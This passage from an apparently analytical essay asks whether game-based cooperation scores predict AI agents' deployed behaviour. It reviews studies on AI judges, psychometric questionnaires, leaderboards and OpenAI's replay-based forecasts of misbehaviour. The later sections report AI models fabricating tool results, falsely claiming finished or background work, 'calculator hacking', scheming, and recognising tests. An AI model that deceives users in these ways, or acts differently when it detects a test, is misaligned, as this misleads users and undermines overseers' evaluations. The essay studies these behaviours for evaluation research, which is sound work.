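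P keeps more agreements than Q with every partner. But if P traded only with R, and Q only with P, then P would keep 81% of its agreements and Q 88%, so Q would look more reliable. A researcher who tested agents only against R would find no difference between Q and R, since both keep 75% of their agreements with R. If every firm traded only with copies of its own model, the logs would cover only the diagonal of the table, and nobody could separate a_i from b_j.

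Because each cell has only one figure, researchers also can't use the model to tell pairing effects from chance. If each cell covered 100 agreements, its standard error would be about 4 points, so most of the pairing effects in this table could be noise. Telling them apart would require more agreements per pair or several separate trials.

When the outcome is joint gain, both partners share one result, so each model's agent and partner terms must be the same and the formula becomes y_ij = μ + a_i + a_j + g_ij + e_ij. A model's a_i then includes how well it gets others to cooperate. a_i is always relative to the models in the table, so replacing R with a more reliable model would lower P's a_i even if P behaved as before.

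### Groups and individuals

Some outcomes belong to a whole group, such as whether a shared budget lasts until the end of the day, and predicting them is different from predicting what each agent does. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) reran a large Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with language models in place of people. Each player had several neighbours and played against all of them over many rounds. The researchers tried nine open models and continued with a version of Llama 4, whose average cooperation came closest to that of the human players. Cooperation among the model's copies fell at first and then levelled off, as it had among the people.

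The model resembled people much less at the level of individual players. In one network of 625 players, people's cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 for the model's copies. In two of the four set-ups, simulated players who each cooperated at random, with a probability equal to the human average rate, matched the spread of human behaviour better than the model did. The copies also responded differently to their neighbours than people did. In one network, copies that had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated, whereas people who had just defected became more likely to.

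The narrow spread isn't surprising, because every player ran on the same model. The match in averages is also less impressive because the researchers had picked the best of nine. But the study shows that evidence about a group's average can't replace evidence about its members. Four agents that each cooperate half the time have the same average as two that always cooperate and two that never do. The average may be enough for a marketplace operator who wants to know whether a shared resource will last, but a firm choosing one agent needs a criterion that researchers have measured for each agent.

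### Errors by AI judges

Software can check whether a payment arrived, but deciding whether "we'll try to deliver by Friday" was a promise takes judgment. With thousands of conversations, another language model will usually make that judgment. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which covers papers written by AI research agents, found that the evidence about false reports came almost entirely from expert reviews or a single AI judge. According to the paper, no known study had checked such verdicts claim by claim against the judgments of people who hadn't seen the verdicts.

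Tang and colleagues ran this kind of check on promises. Two people labelled 300 replies without seeing the AI judge's verdicts. Their labels agreed with the judge's verdicts at a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge tended to report failures that the people didn't see. The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, so it graded its own replies when that model was tested, and the researchers kept those results separate.

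Errors that differ between models can create a false correlation, while errors that affect all models equally mostly make a real one harder to detect. Suppose two models both break 5% of their promises, and the judge catches 90% of these. The judge also wrongly flags some kept promises as broken: 2% for the first model, which writes briefly, and 8% for the second, which writes at length and hedges a lot. It then reports that the models break 6.4% and 12.1% of their promises. If the second model also happens to cooperate less in games, game scores will seem to predict broken promises.

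Researchers can correct the rates if they know how often the judge errs for each model:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

For the second model, this gives (12.1 − 8)/(90 − 8) = 5%, the correct rate. But estimating the error rates requires human labels for both the replies the judge flagged and those it passed. If people label 100 kept promises for each model, a false-alarm rate of 8% has a margin of error of about 5 points, which is as large as the rate of broken promises.

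An AI judge can also get individual cases wrong even when its totals are right. When Navarro-Martinez and Pirla had GPT-4o repeat their review of the leading journals, its shares of papers mentioning each kind of setting correlated 0.81 with theirs. GPT-4o and the researchers each selected 52 papers, but only 33 were the same.

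## What tests of prediction have been run on AI agents?

Nobody seems to have compared agents' cooperation scores with records of what the same agents did in deployment. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) come closest in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They had 41 open-weight models play six games, then had teams of agents built on the same models write scientific reports. Other researchers have tested whether models' self-descriptions predict their behavior, and whether agents' ranks on a public test predict their ranks on a hidden one.

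### Six games, then a scientific report

In the standard set-up, ten copies of a model played each game in two groups of five, and the researchers repeated the game 50 times.

| Game | What each player does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link | Chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus its own | Average effort |
| Common pool | Takes up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100; the rest triples and all ten players share it equally | Average amount taken |
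| Common pool with sanctions | Does the same, then can pay 1 token to make a member of its own group lose 2 | Average amount taken |
| Collective Risk | Contributes up to 10 tokens in each of ten rounds; if the total falls short of 100, everyone has a 50% chance of losing their savings | Average contribution per round |
| O-Ring | Pays to withdraw up to 10 units from a shared pool of 200 for its group's work; every player earns 20 if both groups produce enough | Average amount withdrawn |
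| Public goods | Divides 10 tokens between itself, its group's pool (which doubles) and a pool for everyone (which grows by half) | Average contribution to the group's pool |

For the reports, four teams worked in sequence to describe a dataset, model it, evaluate the model and write up the results. Each team had two or three agents, all running on the same language model. The researchers generated the data themselves, for example on populations of interacting species, so they knew the right answers. The teams shared one budget of between $0.50 and $10, which paid for all the text they read and wrote. The researchers also varied the task, the team size, how much of the budget agents could see, and whether a "theory of mind" prompt asked them to consider what others were thinking. Testing every combination would have cost too much, so they sampled 3,473 pairings of a language model with a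 set of conditions and ran each about five times.

GPT-5.4-mini, which was not one of the 41 models, graded each report from 1 to 5 for accuracy (whether the findings matched the truth), quality (sound methods and specific results) and completeness (whether all seven sections had real content). The analysis rescales these grades to run from 0 to 1.

### From game scores to report scores

Kumar and colleagues fit two equations together. The first treats a model's average score in a game as a noisy measurement of its real tendency:

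ȳ_ig ~ N(θ_ig, SE_ig²).

Here ȳ_ig is model i's average score in game g, θ_ig is the average it would reach over infinitely many repetitions, and N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The standard error SE_ig is the standard deviation across repetitions divided by the square root of their number. The method pulls noisy scores towards the average of all models, so that a lucky series of games isn't mistaken for an extreme disposition. This makes little difference here because the largest standard error is about a quarter of the standard deviation between models, so even the noisiest score moves only about 6% of the way to the average.

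The second equation predicts the score y_ik of model i's reports under condition k:

y_ik ~ N(α + β·θ_i + γ·x_k + δ·b_i, τ²).

Here α is a constant, θ_i holds the model's six game tendencies, x_k describes the condition, such as the task and the budget, and τ is the size of the typical error. The term b_i holds the model's scores on three capability benchmarks, its size, and whether it is a "thinking" variant that reasons before answering. Each coefficient in β is the expected change in a report's score when the model's game score is one standard deviation higher and the equation's other terms stay the same.

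| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Common pool, amount taken | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Common pool with sanctions, amount taken | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Collective Risk contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-Ring withdrawal | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Public goods contribution | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

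The paper's 95% intervals exclude zero for every figure except +0.043. O-Ring withdrawal is the only score whose coefficient has the same sign for all three outcomes. Models that put more effort into Weakest-Link wrote more accurate reports, but the difference of 0.019 is less than a tenth of a grade, and their reports were less complete and of lower quality.

### Did cooperative models write better reports?

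The coefficients give little support to the abstract's claim that models that coordinate well and invest in team production write better reports. In four of the games, some choices are clearly more cooperative: putting in more effort in Weakest-Link, contributing more to the public good, and taking less from either common pool. Of the twelve coefficients for those games, four show more cooperation going with better reports, seven show it going with worse reports, and one is too close to zero to tell.

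In the O-Ring game, which has the most consistent results, it isn't clear what a high score means. If all ten players withdraw w units, each group produces

1000 × (1 − w/20) × (w/10)⁵,

and both groups need at least 50. They produce 23 if everyone withdraws 5 units and 54 if everyone withdraws 6. The best joint result is therefore for everyone to withdraw 6, which leaves each player with 20 − 6 = 14. If everyone withdraws 10, the groups still succeed but each player keeps only 10. Withdrawing more is cooperative up to 6 and wasteful after that, and a single coefficient can't show which of these goes with worse reports. Kumar and colleagues read it both ways. They describe low withdrawal as conserving resources, but their conclusion criticises models that "withdraw from joint processes", although withdrawing units is how a player contributes to its group's work.

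The scores may partly reflect whether a model understood the games. Several small models took 9.5 to 10 tokens from the common pool, chose efforts of 9.9 to 10 in Weakest-Link, and contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round in Collective Risk, where one token per player would have been enough. These models may have picked high numbers in every game, which would look greedy in one and generous in another. Kumar and colleagues also say that these models fail to tell the games apart. The prompts may have added to the confusion, because the public goods prompt printed in the paper gives the group size as eight instead of five.

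Even if the six numbers in a cooperative profile together help predict report scores, it doesn't follow that a developer should pick the most cooperative model.

### Two games that overlap

The largest coefficients in the table, +0.651 and −0.520, belong to the two common-pool games. Taken alone, the first implies that a model one standard deviation above average would outscore a model one below by 1.3, more than the full range of the 0-to-1 scale. But the two games have the same rules apart from the sanctions, so a model that takes a lot in one probably takes a lot in the other. A model one standard deviation higher on both has a predicted score only 0.131 higher (0.651 − 0.520).

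A check by Kumar and colleagues fits this explanation. They had originally estimated both equations together, which meant the report scores could influence the estimated game tendencies, so they refitted the model in two stages, estimating the tendencies from the games alone. For quality, the common-pool coefficient fell from 0.651 to 0.418 and the one with sanctions went from −0.520 to −0.261, but their sum changed little, from 0.131 to 0.157. When predictors overlap, the data often determine their combined effect fairly well but not how to divide it between them.

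Kumar and colleagues interpret the contrast between the two games as a sign that sensitivity to punishment matters more than how much a model takes. This is hard to defend because the coefficients are so unstable. Their signs also fit the interpretation poorly, since among models that took equal amounts without sanctions, those that took more when punishment was possible wrote more complete reports.

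The other results of the two-stage check are more reassuring. The O-Ring coefficients stayed negative and changed little, and the equation still explained about 30% of the variation in accuracy. The share of variation it explained in quality fell from 53% to 41%. The negative link between Weakest-Link effort and completeness shrank from −0.096 to −0.022, and its interval then included zero.

### 3,473 results from 41 models

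Each model has the same six game scores in every condition, but the outcome equation, as printed, has no separate term for each model or family. It therefore treats many results from one model as independent evidence, which makes the intervals too narrow. A separate analysis of what drives behaviour in the games did include terms for model and family.

The 41 models are also closely related. They come from twelve families and nine developers, and 15 of them are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Some pairs share the same weights and differ only in whether the model reasons before it answers. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) calls its sample of 56 models large by current standards but small for studying individual differences. The models don't count equally either. One small Granite model from IBM appears in 179 conditions, while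 Gemma 4 31B, among the most capable models in the study, appears in six.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks covering 41 model endpoints from 12 organisations, handles related models better by calculating intervals from resamples of whole organisations instead of single results. Scores on AgentHarm, a benchmark of whether agents carry out harmful requests, had an association of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Some association is expected, since both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. Two endpoints had no AgentHarm result, and when the researchers filled in a safety score of 0.90 for both, the interval for the association ran from −0.22 to 0.90. Two missing results can leave even an association this strong in doubt, so Kumar and colleagues' much smaller coefficients need at least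 as much caution.

Kumar and colleagues control for capability more carefully than most. Their benchmarks cover following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and mathematics (MATH-500), and they dropped a fourth because it correlated 0.87 with MMLU-Pro. But none of these benchmarks measures whether a model can use tools over many steps, which the report teams had to do. That skill could still explain part of the link between games and reports. Some of the controls also gave odd results. With everything else equal, models with higher MMLU-Pro scores wrote less complete reports (−0.154), which Kumar and colleagues attribute to overlap with model size and other predictors.

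With so few models, some apparent success comes from chance. Once the five capability measures are in the equation, adding six columns of random numbers would account for about 17% of the remaining variation between the 41 model averages. The paper reports how well the equation fits the data used to build it, and this fit includes the contribution of the tasks and the capability scores. A tougher test would be to fit the equation to eleven of the twelve families and predict the reports of the twelfth.

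### Was there anything to cooperate about?

The agents in the report teams had a common goal, and none could gain by making another worse off. The teams rarely ran short of money, although their shared budget was meant to create some tension, since a team that overspent would leave less for the next. At the study's prices and average token counts, a run cost about $0.20 for the median model and less than $0.50, the smallest budget, for 39 of the 41 models. Budget size had no detectable effect on any outcome. The experiments with a simulated energy reserve showed that models can look equally restrained until a resource runs short.

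The teams also contained only copies of one model, so the results can't show whether a cooperative model still does well when it works with an uncooperative one. A firm would want to know this before letting its agent deal with other firms' agents.

To look for traces of cooperative dispositions in the agents' team discussions, Kumar and colleagues counted phrases on cooperative and self-interested themes, such as sharing or claiming credit. After correction for multiple tests, none of the themes was significantly related to cooperation in the games. The researchers note that word counts could miss subtler differences.

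The theory-of-mind prompts provide a more direct test. They moved play in the games slightly closer to the best joint outcome. In the report teams, the same kind of prompting made reports slightly more complete (+0.023) but had no detectable effect on accuracy or quality. Laboratory studies of people seem to predict the effects of changes better than they predict how individuals will behave. The prompting result is discouraging for anyone who hopes the same is true of agents, though it comes from only one change to one prompt.

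Errors by the AI judge are another concern. A second judge, from Google, agreed well with the first on quality and completeness (correlations of 0.88 and 0.83) but less on accuracy (0.59). When two human experts graded 50 reports, the main judge's accuracy grades differed from theirs by 0.76 of a grade on average, about ten times the difference associated with Weakest-Link effort. Averaging over thousands of runs wouldn't remove a preference for one model family's writing style. Contreras warns that AI judges can agree with one another and still diverge from people, so their agreement doesn't rule out such a preference.

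### What the games are good for

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that some unmeasured capability might drive both the game scores and the reports. They describe the result as a predictive association, although in the abstract they go further and call cooperative disposition a distinct property of models. They chose open-weight models partly so that no judge would grade its own work and partly so that others could repeat the experiment. Their code and data are public, so anyone can add the missing terms for model and family and see which associations remain. The one for O-Ring withdrawal seems the most likely to remain, because its sign was consistent and it was stable in the two-stage check.

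They also argue that the games are quick to run. One round of all six takes a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single team run, and about 20 repetitions give a usable score. They estimate that those repetitions take about as long as three team runs. A developer who only wants to know how well a model writes reports in a team could therefore have it write three reports instead. The result would be noisy, but it would measure that work directly.

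The games would be more useful if the same scores also predicted outcomes in negotiation, scheduling and other kinds of work, because a developer would then need to run them only once per model. This is far from certain, because the study tested only one kind of work, and even there, good results on the three outcomes required different profiles of scores.

### Asking models about themselves

A questionnaire would be even easier to run than a game. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* reports when questionnaire answers predict behaviour, using 11 models and four tasks. The tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy (giving in to social pressure), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. Before each task, models answered either general personality questions or questions about the behaviour being tested, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully. The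 researchers ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and prompts, then correlated its answers with its behaviour across those combinations.

When the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation, the average correlation for the specific questions was 0.40 on the first three tasks, about as high as for people. For the general questions, it never rose above 0.07. The next table shows the results for the specific questions when the researchers moved the task to a separate conversation. The last column gives the correlation between a model's behaviour in the two arrangements.

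| Task | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour across the two arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The separate conversations are closer to deployment, where an agent has no earlier questionnaire to stay consistent with. In them, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation between answers and behaviour. Giving models a detailed persona made their answers more stable across conversations but didn't make their behaviour match those answers. On implicit bias, the more firmly a model's answers expressed an intention to avoid bias, the more bias it showed.

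The last column shows that sycophancy in one arrangement was unrelated to sycophancy in the other, so no fixed score could have predicted both. Cooperation researchers could borrow this check and test whether an agent treats its partners consistently before asking whether a game predicts how it treats them.

All these correlations are within single models. They show whether the settings that make a model say it is cautious also make it act cautiously. A buyer choosing between two models needs to know whether the one that says it is more cautious will also act more cautiously, and studies that compare models are less encouraging. Contreras, for example, found that models' answers to a questionnaire barely matched their behaviour, except on verbosity. Unsuitable human personality terms can't explain the mismatch, because the questionnaire was built around ways in which AI models actually differ.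 *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2026) examined tests of sexism, racism and morality, and found that scores sometimes ran opposite to models' behaviour in later tasks.

Past behaviour towards the same partner may be a better guide. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multiagent Coordination*, agents rated their partners' warmth and competence from past interactions, and these ratings predicted what the partners did next. Using the ratings cut the payoffs lost in economic games by 45% to 77% and improved performance on a more complex benchmark by 3% to 29%. However, the agents learned about their partners while interacting with them, so this is evidence for keeping track records rather than for testing agents in advance.

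### Public and hidden rankings

Even when the kind of work stays the same, a ranking of agents may not hold on new cases. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) examines this in a competition for agents that maintain industrial equipment. All the agents ran on the same Llama 3 model. In the planning track, teams could change the prompts that produced a plan, and in the execution track they could change the software that carried it out. The organisers took each team's best entry on 11 public scenarios and ran it on 11 hidden ones, which involved other types of equipment.

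| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Different public scores | 8 | 5 |

Patel, Shyalika and colleagues conclude that public execution scores carry no signal about hidden performance. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from 13 teams with only five different scores between them. In a score based on 11 scenarios, each scenario is worth about 9 points, and with an average success rate of 55%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of up to 15 points. Two scores this noisy can be almost unrelated even if some agents really are better than others.

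In the planning track, the ranking changed fairly little, but scores fell by 11 points. Harder scenarios may explain part of the drop. Selection probably explains some of it too, because a team's best public result out of many attempts tends to be partly luck. Selection would inflate a cooperation score in the same way if a developer tried dozens of prompts and reported the score of the best one.

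*Beyond Static Leaderboards* by Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, gives a 95% interval of −0.64 to 0.45 for the execution result and calls it "suggestive only". They propose ranking agents by how well their results hold up outside the original test, which could be checked by holding back some scenarios, holding back a whole type of equipment, or rewording the requests without changing their meaning. They consider the first check so weak that passing it is little evidence. They commit to calling their position refuted if rankings prove stable, which would require, among other things, a correlation of 0.85 or higher in at least two of the three checks.

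Researchers could apply all three checks to cooperation scores without deployment data, by holding back some rounds, a whole game, or a wording. A score that failed them would be unlikely to predict anything in real use. Passing them would still leave open whether the score predicts how agents behave in deployment. That question is also open for maintenance agents, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data linking their rankings to outcomes in deployed systems, such as how often human operators override an agent.

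## Should predictions be fixed before the outcomes are known?

A researcher who already knows how agents behaved can usually find some version of a cooperation score that fits. For example, a researcher with outcomes for 25 unrelated models might try 20 versions of a score, changing the opponents, the wording or the number of rounds. Even if the versions were independent of one another and unrelated to the outcomes, the best of the 20 would have a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the outcomes on average. Anyone who saw only that version would think the measure worked. Fixing the prediction before the outcomes are known prevents this error, though others remain possible.

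### What each design rules out

| Design | Can researchers choose the outcome afterwards? | Can they tune the score to fit? | Can training on the games mislead them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concurrent | Yes, unless they register a plan first | Yes, unless they register a plan first | Yes |
| Outcome-blinded | No, if they know nothing about the outcomes | No, if they know nothing about the outcomes | Yes |
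| Prospective | No | No | Yes, but the forecasts will then miss |

In a retrospective study, a researcher can look through records of late payments, broken promises and disputes, then report only whichever one the game scores predicted. A concurrent study has the same weakness unless the researcher sets a plan in advance, but its scores and outcomes at least come from the same version of the agent.

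In an outcome-blinded study, the outcomes may already exist, but the researchers fix their forecasts before looking at them. Outsiders have to trust that nobody looked first. The researchers may also know more about the outcomes than they realise, for instance from complaints about the model or from colleagues who have seen the logs.

Anyone can check the dates of prospective forecasts to confirm that they were made before the outcomes were known. A prospective study also matches how a buyer would use a cooperation score, because the buyer has to choose an agent before seeing how it behaves.

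None of these designs stops a developer from training a model on the games. If that training raised the model's score but left its behaviour in deployment unchanged, a prospective study would reveal the problem because its forecasts would be too optimistic. To prevent the problem, researchers need games that didn't exist when the model's training ended.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

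The best worked example of forecasting an AI model's behaviour is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers forecast how often new chat models would misbehave and compared the forecasts with real use. The study covers a model's replies to people in ChatGPT, with no other agent involved, so it isn't about cooperation. But it has dated forecasts, simple baselines for comparison and a public account of its errors, and no study of cooperation scores seems to have all three.

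The researchers randomly sampled users' conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking labelled these replies, using a fixed set of instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. The forecast for each kind was the share of replies that contained it. After release, GPT-5 Thinking labelled the new model's real replies in the same way, and the researchers compared the two rates.

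They used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details. They left out business customers, coding agents, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve models.

The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harm to vulnerable users, such as harassment, extremism and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of deception or shirking. Some of these resemble dishonest reports one agent might give another, such as made-up tool results and false claims to have finished a task or to be working in the background.

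The researchers registered three hypotheses for GPT-5.4 Thinking:

- The forecasts would be more accurate than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, the previous model.
- They would be more accurate than forecasts based on Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. For each category, the researchers fitted a line relating three earlier models' failure rates on these prompts to their rates in real use.
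- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in about 3 or more replies per 100,000.

To score a forecast rate p against K cases in N real replies, they calculated

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

The loss is low when the forecast assigned a high probability to the observed number of cases. A forecaster minimises their expected loss by reporting the rate they believe. The same proportional error increases the loss more when the behaviour is common.

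For the third hypothesis, the threshold depends on the sample size. A behaviour occurring in 2.86 replies per 100,000 would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 replies, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers assumed that their audit would let them notice anything that appeared ten times, and they found nothing new. The evidence for that assumption is thin, consisting of one fairly common behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1 and that they would have caught with the audit. In its summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI warns that the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A serious harm to outsiders could easily be rarer than that.

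### One model, three sets of results

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, which they say was before release. However, they also say that their measurement period started on 12 March, seven days after release, which would put the release on 5 March. A time zone difference may explain the one-day discrepancy, and the forecasts preceded the measurement period either way.

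The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, more than six weeks after people began using GPT-5.4. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They then found two mistakes. A programming error had weakened the Challenging Prompts baseline, and someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which weakened the other baseline. The table shows in how many categories the forecasts beat each baseline, with the p-value for the average difference.

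| Version | Against the previous model's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

Only the 6 March forecasts were fully prospective, and they support neither of the first two hypotheses. The final p-value of 0.047 is below the usual 5% threshold, but Williams and colleagues don't count it as confirmation because they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes. It is also only narrowly below the threshold. The p-value is the share of the 512 possible sign combinations for the nine differences that give an average at least as favourable as the real one. There were 24 such combinations, and 26 would have put the p-value above 5%.

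The April results may be better simply because the update improved the simulation, as intended. But outsiders can't tell whether six weeks of experience with GPT-5.4 influenced which parts of the simulation the team chose to improve. OpenAI's summary calls the predictions "pre-registered", a term that applies to both the March and the April versions.

The April update didn't improve every forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, estimated a harassment rate that works out to 46.6 cases per 100,000 replies. The update lowered the forecast to 36.5, but the actual rate was 63.4.

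Williams and colleagues published all three rows, including the ones that make their method look worse. Without the registrations, a reader might have seen only the 0.006 or the 0.047.

### Why a correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds

Across 20 categories and three releases, the forecasts correlated at 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 7. But GPT-5.2's old rates predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour nearly as well as the forecasts did.

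| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

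Across all 20 categories, the correlation with GPT-5.4's real rates is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

This happens because some categories are much more common than others. In both models, the most common misbehaviour occurred more than 100 times as often as the rarest, while the rates for most categories differed by less than a factor of two between the models. A forecaster can therefore get a high correlation just by knowing which kinds of misbehaviour are common. This doesn't help a buyer choosing between the two models, who needs to know how they differ.

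A better check is whether the forecasts predicted the changes. On the same logarithmic scale, the correlation between the forecast and actual changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is only 0.39. It rises to about 0.73 without calculator hacking, which had the worst forecast, but registration should prevent such exclusions after the results are known.

A researcher studying purchasing agents could easily make the same mistake. If they pooled late payments, cancelled orders and fraud, almost any forecast would correctly rank late payments as more common than fraud. They should instead compare agents on each outcome separately.

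Williams and colleagues put more weight on the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In those categories, the forecasts beat the previous model's rates in 8 of 11 cases, compared with 3 of 9 where the rates changed less. Some of this difference is automatic, because the old rate is a poor forecast wherever the rate changed a lot. Also, nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much.

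The results for direction are better evidence that the simulation improves prediction. It correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 large changes among disallowed-content categories over three releases. Predictions based on Challenging Prompts were correct for 7 of 13.

The scoring rule also strongly affected the comparison with the previous model's rates. It gives more weight to common behaviours, so three of the 20 categories account for about four fifths of the differences in loss. The forecasts did much worse than the old rates on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools. A rule that weighted all categories equally might have favoured the forecasts, so researchers need to choose the rule before they know which one gives the result they want.

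### The largest miss and the baseline most like a game

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment, so that any remaining gap had to come from the simulation rather than from changes in what users asked. The simulation turned out to be the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect a difference between the software that generated the replies and the software that runs ChatGPT, and they have since fixed it.

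Challenging Prompts is the method in the study most like a cooperation score. Researchers measure a model on a special set of cases, then use data from earlier models to convert the result into a predicted rate in real use. This conversion can be far off. GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on the prompts about non-violent crime, so the fitted line forecast 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. The line was based on three models, which is a weak basis for a forecast, and a study of cooperation scores might have only a few more.

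Replay samples the behaviour itself, in situations that people brought to the model. A firm with suitable logs might do better to replay its agent's past deals than to run games. Replay is harder when the other party is also an agent, because its next message depends on what the new model has just written. Williams and colleagues simulated only one reply at a time. In preliminary tests, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts, but a purchasing agent may break a promise many messages after making it.

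### A baseline for cooperation scores

The lesson for cooperation studies is to include a forecast that takes no effort. If an agent's previous version kept 90% of its agreements, the simplest forecast is that the new version will also keep 90%. For an agent with no earlier version, researchers can use the average for the marketplace. They can then report how much the games improve on it:

improvement = 1 − (average error of the game forecast / average error of the baseline).

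If the baseline is off by 4 percentage points on average and the game forecast by 3, the improvement is 25%. A result of zero or below means that the game forecast was no more accurate than the baseline.

This baseline is hard to beat when a new version resembles the old one. The games might be most valuable when a developer changes its training method, because past conduct is then a poor guide. To test this, researchers would have to predict which updates will bring large changes, instead of picking them out afterwards.

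### Can models tell a replay from real use?

One reason to replay real conversations is that they look less like tests. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2, using its real conversations, replayed ones and a range of standard tests. The table includes their tests for scheming, where a model secretly works against its instructions. One of these tests, a Prisoner's Dilemma, also has its own column.

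| | Real use | Replay | All scheming tests | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls it a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning discusses oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 0.3% |

For the first row, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished record and judged whether it came from a test. It correctly identified all 299 Prisoner's Dilemma records as tests, but the copies that played the game never mentioned an alignment test in their reasoning. A researcher who read the reasoning to screen out suspicious runs would have found almost none. The lack of such mentions is therefore weak evidence that a model took the game for real, though the result doesn't prove that the players knew they were in a test or changed their behaviour because of it.

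Replays may be easier to recognise when agents use tools, because another language model has to make up the tools' responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original records. Those records came from a mix of models, so OpenAI puts more trust in a check in which a judge saw the original and the replay side by side. The judge mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

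Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in these tasks and Sol received 73. The gap was about as large when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, though the Prisoner's Dilemma result suggests that this may not catch every case. Both models faced the same tasks, so differences in what people asked for can't explain the gap. Cooperation researchers could copy this design by having two purchasing agents take over the same negotiation at the same point.

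### Models, users and partners change

An agent may change between a forecast in March and the outcomes in May. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update to two models that kept their names. OpenAI announced that update, but a developer can also change a model or its standing instructions without telling anyone. Researchers would then be comparing one agent's score with a different agent's conduct. They can guard against this by logging the exact version with every deal, where the developer provides one, and by rerunning a few of the games each week to check for sudden shifts in the results.

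A model's behaviour varies even while its name stays the same. In Williams and colleagues' data, the typical category varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. Changes to the standing instructions may explain some of this. A study that measures outcomes for only two weeks could therefore get a different answer if it measured them a month later.

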